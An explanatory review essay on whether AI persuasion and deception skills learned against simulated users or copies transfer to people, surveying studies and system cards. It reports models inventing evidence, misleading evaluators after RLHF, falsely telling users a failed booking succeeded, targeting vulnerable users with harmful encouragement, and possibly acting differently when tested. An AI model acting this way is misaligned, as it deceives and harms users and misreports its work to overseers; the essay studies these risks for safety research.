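In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They made one simulated user by prompting a language model to role-play a person with a particular goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. They made another by training the same model on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

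They then trained two copies of a small assistant, one with each simulator. After each conversation of up to five exchanges, two other language models scored how well the assistant had met the user's goal, and the assistant learned from the scores. Both copies had the same starting model, scoring and learning method, so they differed only in the simulated user they had practised with.

Finally, 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks, such as a blog post about taking up a new language. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. The table combines these choices with the 0-to-100 scores from simulated conversations.

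| Assistant's training partner | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| User trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Practising with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. People preferred the assistant that had practised with the more realistic simulated user, both to the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and to the one that had practised with the role-playing user (57.3%).

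The scores with an unfamiliar simulator were an early sign of this. The first assistant gained only 12 points when it talked to the simulated user trained on real messages. The second assistant had trained with that simulated user, which might have given it an advantage, so Suh and colleagues built a third simulator from conversations with different chatbots in a different period. The second assistant still led, by 82.8 to 73.0. Like cross-play, testing with a simulator not used in training can reveal a problem before any people are involved.

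Better role-playing helped somewhat. On a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting the practice conversations with a real user's first message raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the more realistic user reached 68.4%. Using a larger model for the role-playing user brought no significant improvement, perhaps because a larger model can write more fluently without writing more like a person. Increasing the realistic user from 14 to 32 billion parameters, however, raised its assistant's figure to 75.0%.

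This agrees with the cooking game, where agents that practised with a model of human play did better with people than self-play agents. But Suh and colleagues measured helpfulness, not manipulation, and winning 58% of comparisons is a modest advantage. The method would work the same way if the model were rewarded for changing the user's mind. The results suggest that manipulative skill would also be more likely to transfer if the model had practised on a simulated user built from real messages, though Suh and colleagues didn't test this.

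### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou and colleagues showed what role-playing models get wrong by comparing 31 of these simulators with 451 people. Both played the same customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, and dealt with the same AI agent. The researchers gave each simulator a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembled people. The score averages six measures, including the customers' style, how they share information, how they react to errors and how often the agent succeeds with them.

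The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15%. Short messages made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give a name, email address and order number all at once, and they complained less. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators.

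Simulators also gave different ratings from people afterward. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and gave more positive answers about using it again. Persuasion studies that ask a simulated listener whether it has changed its mind may therefore get misleading answers.

Four simulators trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, well below the best general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat, as was the successful simulator of Suh and colleagues. The difference in results may come from the task, since customer service requires a simulator to keep to a detailed role, and UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Its smaller size may also matter. Suh and colleagues also measured how useful a simulator was as a training partner, whereas this scale measures how closely it resembles people.

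### A target that is too rational

A simulated target can also be harder to persuade than people are. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all nine, while the target starts without four of them.

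Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target initially prefers C, and would prefer B if it knew everything. It will choose A only if the persuader reveals two particular facts and withholds two others. In one condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes. In the other, the persuader has to ask for this information or infer it.

The first target was a bot that answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information. It always chooses the proposal that looks best given its preferences and the facts it has, so flattery and rhetoric have no effect.

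Revealing facts at random rarely works. Two of the nine facts help the persuader, two ruin the plan and five make no difference. If the persuader makes n random picks, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then picking both helpful facts from the remaining seven. Their product is highest at six picks, at about 0.22 × 0.34, or 7.5%.

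Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. They first used a bot as the target, then used people in two further experiments. The table shows how often the persuaders succeeded.

| Target | o3, information hidden | People, information hidden | o3, information visible | People, information visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
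| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own opinions | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the bot's preferences were hidden, o3 did no better than it would have by revealing facts at random. It asked the bot fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 compared with 2.5). When it could see the preferences, it succeeded far more often than people, so its main difficulty seems to have been finding out what the bot knew and wanted rather than deciding which facts to reveal.

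In the second experiment, human targets received the same kind of preferences as the bot, and a $1 bonus if they chose the best proposal according to those preferences. With the information hidden, o3 now succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). o3 was still no better at asking questions, averaging only 0.4 a game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the bot in 2% of these games, whether o3 or a person had written them.

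The researchers had to exclude more than half of the 413 games. 47 were never finished, and in another 182, the target's choice before the conversation didn't match the assigned preferences. That left 184 games, including 43 with o3 and hidden information. Since about half of the finished games failed this check, many targets may not have understood their role. With only three proposals to choose from, some confused targets would have passed by luck, so the remaining games may include them too.

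In the third experiment, people judged the proposals by their own opinions, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. o3 and human persuaders did about equally well when they couldn't see the survey answers. When they could, o3 succeeded significantly more often than the human persuaders (p = 0.01). Only 146 of 422 games remained after exclusions, and o3's 94% success rate comes from 18 of them. Its advantage over human persuaders held up when the researchers relaxed the exclusions, but the evidence that seeing the answers helped o3 did not.

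o3 could persuade people whose preferences it didn't know, because people respond to things that the bot ignores. A developer who tested it only on the bot would have concluded that it couldn't. People often volunteered what they cared about. If two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, while people could go along with the persuader. People with their own opinions could also change what they valued. In one conversation, o3 seemed to try to change a person's values by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

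Assuming a perfect opponent is cautious in two-player poker but not when assessing manipulation, because a model that fails to persuade a perfectly rational target may still succeed with people.

The results aren't clear evidence of manipulation, though. In the second experiment, people almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have made from the same information, and in 19% of games they made a better one, so human mistakes don't explain most of the persuaders' success. The third experiment is harder to judge because the persuader could change the target's preferences. o3 also hadn't trained on this game, so the experiments test how well success with a simulated target predicts success with people, not what a model learns by practising on one.

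### The same success rate for different reasons

A model may succeed equally often with simulated and real people but persuade different kinds of people in each group. In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) had language models play an emergency operator trying to convince residents to leave before a wildfire arrived. They compared three operators. One had only basic instructions, another could look up examples from earlier conversations, and the third, DiPS, chose a persuasion style for each message. DiPS had learned from recorded conversations which styles tended to lead residents to agree.

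GPT-4o-mini first played nine residents, having three conversations as each resident with each operator. Human participants then played the same residents in 54 conversations with each operator. The participants were acting in a web chat and weren't in danger, so even their responses may differ from those of real residents.

| Operator | Success with simulated residents | Success with people playing residents | Success with revised simulated residents |
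|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 81% | 74% | 88% |
| Looks up examples | 78% | 68% | 78% |
| DiPS | 63% | 79% | 92% |
| Average | 74% | 74% | 86% |

The averages match in the first two columns, but DiPS came last with the simulated residents and first with people. The results for individual residents differed even more. DiPS failed to persuade the simulated Mary, a 77-year-old who lives alone with a small dog, in all three conversations, but it persuaded seven of the eight people who played her. With so few conversations, some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a developer who relied on the simulation would have rejected DiPS, the operator that worked best with people.

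Zhang and colleagues then gave the simulated residents more specific reasons to refuse. For example, Ross, who is stranded in a van with elderly passengers, now needed a concrete transport plan before he would agree. They also gave DiPS more detailed instructions. After these changes, the operators ranked in the same order as they had with people. But the researchers had used the earlier human results to guide the changes and didn't test the new version on more people, so the matching order doesn't independently confirm that the revised simulation is accurate.

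The operators succeeded in 77% to 84% of conversations when the human participants behaved as expected, but in only 47% to 60% when participants made new demands or otherwise departed from the script. A simulator that follows its character description too closely would hide this weakness.

### From one model listener to another

If a persuader has learned only the quirks of one simulated listener, its skill should disappear when another model takes the listener's place. Cheng and You (2025) tested this in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They rewarded a small Llama model for increasing a larger Llama model's agreement with a claim, measured on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. They then tested the small model on two listener models from other developers, with three rounds of persuasion in each conversation.

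| Listener | Average movement before training | Average movement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (the training partner) | 0.21 points | 0.38 points |
| Mistral | 1.34 points | 1.67 points |
| Qwen | 0.80 points | 0.86 points |

The improvement carried over to Mistral and slightly to Qwen, but the choice of listener mattered much more than the training. Even the untrained persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama, so the amount of movement alone is weak evidence of how persuasive a model would be with people. The persuader never tried to change the minds of the study's 45 human participants, who only read transcripts and assessed the listener's decisions.

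Liu and colleagues gave their simulated listeners more reasons to resist. Some feel strongly about a belief, some see the proposal as a threat to their identity, and some dislike pressure. The persuader isn't told which kind of listener it has. The instructions also make a listener permanently resistant to any strategy the persuader has used more than twice without progress.

To reward individual messages, the researchers regularly asked the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. They did this in a separate copy of the conversation that the persuader couldn't see. For each question, they calculated

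s = probability of "yes" − probability of "no"

and rewarded the persuader with half the change in s, averaged over the three questions. Suppose a message raises the probability of "yes" from 30% to 60% and lowers the probability of "no" from 70% to 40%. Then s rises from −0.4 to 0.2, which contributes 0.3 to that average. The persuader also received a reward for the final result, ranging from 3 for full agreement to −3 for a refusal, adjusted by a judge's score for its strategy.

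After training, 52.5% of 120 test conversations ended in full agreement, compared with 35.8% for a persuader trained without the reward for individual messages. When the researchers doubled the weight of that reward, the best version reached only 30.0%, even though the listener reported feeling just as open. A model can thus learn to improve a simulated listener's answers without getting the result the developer wanted.

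The persuader had practised only with a listener based on Qwen3-14B. Across 60 scenarios, it got full agreement 52% of the time from that listener, 75% from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better with each listener than the untrained persuaders in the comparison. Unlike o3 in the game with human targets, it also learned to ask about the listener's concerns, and did so in about 80% of its opening messages.

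These experiments make it unlikely that the persuaders had learned only tricks specific to one model. But all the listeners were language models, and Liu and colleagues say that transfer to people remains an open question.

### Listeners that change their minds more like people

A model that practises persuasion learns whatever works on its listener. If the listener gives in to mere repetition, the model may learn to repeat itself. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that ordinary simulated listeners do give in to mere repetition.

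GPT-5 first tried to change people's minds on claims such as that social media makes people stupid. After each message, people rated their agreement from 0 to 100. In an analysis of 84 conversations, 44 people barely changed their minds. The other 40 shifted a lot early on, then moved partway back to their original position.

The researchers then tested language models as listeners. A crude persuader that only declared the claim true or false in every message moved an ordinary simulated listener more on average than GPT-5 did. It came second when the researchers ranked it with five leading language models.

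Simulated listeners can also be easier to move in one direction than the other. In one example, a listener given a description of how its beliefs were related went from almost complete disagreement with voting rights for felons to 93% agreement after four supporting messages. When it started at 99% agreement, four opposing messages didn't move it at all.

To make a more realistic listener, Moore and colleagues stored its beliefs in a Bayesian network outside the language model. The network connects the main claim to a few related beliefs, such as the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model first divides the persuader's message into separate arguments. A fixed rule then adjusts the probabilities of the beliefs each argument concerns, which in turn affects the probability of the main claim. Finally, the language model writes a reply that reflects the updated beliefs.

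With this listener, the crude persuader came last of the six. GPT-5.4 rated the listener's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary listener. But a language model's rating is weak evidence that something behaves like a person. The new listener was only slightly better than the ordinary one at reproducing how particular people's beliefs had changed, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145. GPT-5 was the persuader in all the human conversations, so those conversations don't show how people would respond to the crude persuader.

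Another approach is to build listeners from equations that describe common biases. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, start with a listener that follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability after new evidence. They then define others that depart from it. One of them is too slow to change its mind:

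new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief given by Bayes' rule

Suppose a juror thinks there is a 40% chance that a defendant is guilty, and new evidence should raise this to 80%. If χ is 0.5, the juror moves only to 60%. Other equations describe people who give too little weight to their starting belief or too much to the evidence.

Cheng and colleagues tested these listeners on records of historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with the persuader as prosecutor. Large language models could follow the equations when instructed to, while small ones needed training. Small persuaders that practised with different kinds of listeners changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than ones that practised only with Bayesian listeners, even when the final listener was GPT-5-mini. This applies the idea of a varied partner population to persuasion, but the skill can transfer to people only if the population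 includes the ways people actually respond.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses real conversations to decide how its simulated users should vary. A language model repeatedly revises a program that gives the simulated users different personas, such as terse, sceptical, frustrated or vague. The program scores well if a classifier mistakes the resulting conversations for human ones and if the conversations together cover the range of behaviour in the real data. The real customer service data came from the study by Zhou and colleagues. Human annotators took the simulated users for people 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as they did the usual simulators.

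Training an agent with these users also raised its success on tasks with real people by 23% over the default baselines. Like the study by Suh and colleagues, this is evidence that realistic practice partners can help a skill transfer, but in both cases the skill is helpfulness. Moore and colleagues leave to future work whether models that practise persuading simulated listeners, and succeed, can also persuade people.

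## What the evidence implies for deception risk

The same experiments can support opposite conclusions about whether self-play makes AI systems more dangerous to people. The reassuring argument has three premises:

1. Self-play rewards an agent only for what works on its copies.
2. What works on copies mostly depends on habits and weaknesses that people don't share.
3. An agent can deceive people only with skills that work on them.

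If all three premises are true, self-play shouldn't make an agent much better at deceiving people. Pure self-play satisfies the premise about rewards by definition. The premise about habits fits the Hanabi agents' private hints. It also fits the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, which lost most of its influence when it faced a different kind of victim, and the language model of Liao and colleagues, which reached more deals with people but didn't get more out of each one.

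The best objection to the argument against transfer is that some deception depends only on what the listener can't see. A poker bluff works on a person and on a copy because neither can see the bluffer's cards, and a false claim about a hidden fact can work on both for the same reason. Copies of a language model also read ordinary English, so people can usually understand the lies that work on a copy. The argument against transfer is therefore much stronger for agents with private codes than for chatbots.

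The worried argument is specifically about language models:

1. They learn from human text, which is full of ways to deceive people.
2. People respond to things that a perfectly rational listener would ignore.
3. A little further training may therefore be enough to make a model good at manipulating people.

The Werewolf agent illustrates the premise about human text, because GPT-3.5 could already write a convincing lie and self-play only had to teach the agent when to use one. For the premise about people, the example is OpenAI's o3. When it couldn't see its target's preferences, it persuaded people far more often than it persuaded the rational bot. Moore and colleagues didn't tell the human participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

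The premise about further training has the weakest support. No study has shown that practising only on copies or simulated listeners makes a language model better at manipulating people. The Werewolf study comes closest, but it didn't measure what people believed. The 2017 bargaining agent did worse with people after practising against a copy.

### What changes people's minds

Large trials with people suggest that language models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK each discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after.

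Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 for models told to focus on facts and evidence. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

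This is evidence against the idea that models succeed mainly by finding each person's weak spot. But the information was often wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A person who believes a false claim is also misled even if a true one would have been just as persuasive.

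In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise with the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI still did better by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and started almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

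AI also affected people's behavior. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

These trials tested persuasion, which can be honest. The researchers used general-purpose models with written instructions, so the models could out-persuade experts without special practice against copies. Even if self-play adds nothing to this ability, a developer can't assume a model is harmless in conversation.

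### How well a model deceives and how often it tries

Training can change a model's ability to deceive (how well it succeeds when it tries) without changing its tendency to deceive (how often it tries), and vice versa.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as turning someone against a policy. In one condition, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive.

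In conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing what people believed and did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. However, the version instructed to manipulate did better on some measures in finance and health.

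In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasion training affects the tendency, using the same Old Bailey trials as Cheng and colleagues. A small language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and sent three messages to a larger model playing a juror. After each message, the juror gave its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in this probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

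Training raised one prosecutor's average gain against a stubborn juror from 49 to 86 percentage points, enough to move the juror's belief from 10% to about 96%. The number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutors also pressed the juror harder, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

The habit spread to settings the models hadn't trained in. They invented substantially more claims when they played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. The number more than doubled for the larger of the two main models.

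Some of these claims may have been mistakes. When asked whether claims they had invented were in the evidence, the models answered less accurately as training went on. Further training made them almost perfect at recognizing invented claims, but they used dishonest and coercive tactics about as often as before.

Penalizing those tactics worked better, cutting their use by more than half, but the models also gained much less persuasive power. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also found that training can make models less deceptive. The models they tested were deceptive in about 26% of their messages even when their goals seemed harmless. When the researchers rewarded a model for leaving its listener with accurate beliefs, it was deceptive 77.6% less than other models trained to follow instructions.

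The juror in Wei and colleagues' experiments was always a language model, so the results don't show that the invented evidence would convince a person. People may well be harder to fool, but the model may still invent evidence when it talks to them, in which case its tendency to invent evidence would have transferred without its skill at convincing the listener.

A model that lies more often but less convincingly after training could still do more harm than before. Suppose people used to hear one invented claim per conversation and believed it half the time, for an average of 0.5 false beliefs. If they now hear six and believe only a fifth of them, the average rises to 1.2. People can also believe a clumsy lie when they have no way to check it.

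Developers can catch frequent, clumsy lies more easily than rare, skilful ones, and people who notice a lie may stop trusting the model. But developers have to check for lies directly, because a test that measured only how far the model moved people's opinions could miss them.

### Learning from people's reactions

If a model is rewarded based on people's reactions, its skill doesn't have to transfer from copies to people. Training reinforces whatever gets a good reaction, including flattery and lies. Many developers already use a form of this training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to earn high predicted ratings.

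Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects people's judgement. Their model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. New evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and were paid more for judging correctly.

Training barely improved the model's accuracy but made its wrong answers more convincing. When the model was wrong, evaluators accepted its answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% afterward. The trained model selected misleading evidence, invented some, and argued consistently for false conclusions.

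A similar experiment with computer programs raised evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers by 18.3 percentage points. Because evaluators mostly ran a few simple checks, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' checks and were harder to read.

The models misled evaluators they had never trained with, although nobody had told them to mislead anyone. This is the clearest case of a misleading skill transferring to real people after training on stand-ins for human judgement. However, the models were small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

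The 2025 persuasion trial used a similar method to change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations with people to predict which reply would persuade someone most. They had a persuader write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one the model rated highest. With Meta's open Llama models, this made the persuader 2.3 points more effective and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

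After extra training, the smallest Llama model shifted people's views by about 9 points, up from about 6, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. The training used little computing power, which supports the concern's premise that a little extra training can be enough. But it required tens of thousands of conversations with people, and the leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training the Llama models only to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations brought no significant gain.

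A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings could also learn whom to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to say a booking had gone through when the booking system had failed, because the users couldn't see the error and rated good news more highly.

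In therapy-like conversations, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why so few users can be enough to reward harmful behaviour. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 20 approve only of harmful encouragement and 980 approve only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and encouraging everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the users apart and give each group what it approves of gets all 1,000. It loses no approval from the 980 by encouraging the 20, and a developer who checks a few random conversations will probably never see the harmful behaviour.

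Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often failed to detect the change. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

The users were simulated, and the researchers had written hints of gullibility or independence into their backgrounds, so vulnerability may be harder to spot in real users. But the incentive would be the same with real users, and the model would also learn from their ratings which tactics worked on them.

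### Safety tests with a model as the victim

Researchers can't ethically seriously harm people to find out whether a model can, so they often use another model as the victim. The choice of victim can greatly change the result.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had one model try to get another to approve requests it should have rejected, such as computer code with a security flaw. Among valid attempts, deception raised the approval rate by about 36 percentage points, persuasion by 18 and threats by 15. Part of each increase may be because the models using these tactics could keep trying after a refusal, while those in the comparison group couldn't.

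The researchers also had models negotiate a meeting time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target, instructions to persuade lowered the other model's score in five of six pairings. Sonnet tended to offer a compromise, the other model held out for its first choice, and they often ended with no meeting. With the other two targets, the same instructions raised the score in seven of 12 pairings.

In a third kind of test, one research agent tried to divert another's project. Persuasion made the target change direction 21 percentage points more often on average, but more than 62 points more often when Sonnet tried to persuade a copy of itself. A developer who tested only that pairing would get an estimate about three times the average.

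The targets usually recognized threats and said they were irrelevant to the decision. A person who feared losing their job might react differently, so this kind of test could understate the danger of threats. Claude models almost never made threats in the approval tests, which is evidence that they are unlikely to threaten people, but not that they would be bad at it.

AI companies face the same problem when they test new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of Mythos without safeguards, tested on running an influence campaign, scored in the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test had apparently become too easy to distinguish between strong models. It also reports that Mythos is less honest under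 pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos more often follows instructions to state something it knows is false if it judges the harm to be low.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than an earlier model to requests for help with fraud. This result reflects what the model is willing to do and doesn't measure how well it could deceive someone. OpenAI also warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

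Google tested manipulation on human participants for its Gemini 3 model card, and Akbulut and colleagues describe the method. Even results with people didn't carry over easily from one topic or country to another. The model was most effective in conversations about finance and least effective in those about health, and results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. Conversations with simulated people also contained more manipulative tactics than those with real people, so a simulation can exaggerate a model's tendency to manipulate as well as its ability.

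A test with a model as the victim will therefore overstate the danger if the victim believes whatever it hears, as Abdulhai and colleagues' deliberately unsuspicious listener might, or gives in to mere repetition. It will also understate the danger if the victim ignores things that sway people, as the rational bot did with o3. A low score is reassuring only if researchers have checked that the victim is at least as easy to influence as the people the model will meet, and in the same ways.

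### People who learn to resist

People can also become harder to manipulate. Students in the trivia games came to distrust the assistant that lied to them, and chess players improved with practice against Leela. Liu and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people pushed back against repeated pressure and became resistant to arguments they heard too often. An agent that has learned to repeat a demand until its copy gives in may therefore do worse with people the longer it tries.

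Brief training may help people resist manipulation before any harm occurs. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and picked the responses that would earn the highest reward. The tutorial also explained how models use emotional appeals and personal information to persuade. Another 133 people instead watched a video about the history of AI.

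Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no particular cause, or steered them toward a particular hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half of the untrained people would have agreed, about 37% of the trained people would.

The evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.045), and the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of between 4% and 65%. The persuasion followed the tutorial in the same session, so the effect may fade. The tutorial also seems to have made people less likely to give to charity, which suggests it made them more cautious in general as well as better at recognizing manipulation. But among those who paid, trained people gave more to the charity than untrained people ($72 compared with $63) and less to the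 chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61).

Knowing about the subject may also help people resist AI persuasion. In the 2026 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Labelling messages as AI-generated is less promising, since Fan and colleagues cite studies in which labels didn't reliably reduce the messages' influence.

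The chatbots in the tutorial study hadn't practised on people who had taken the tutorial. A model that kept learning from users' reactions could adapt to better-informed users.
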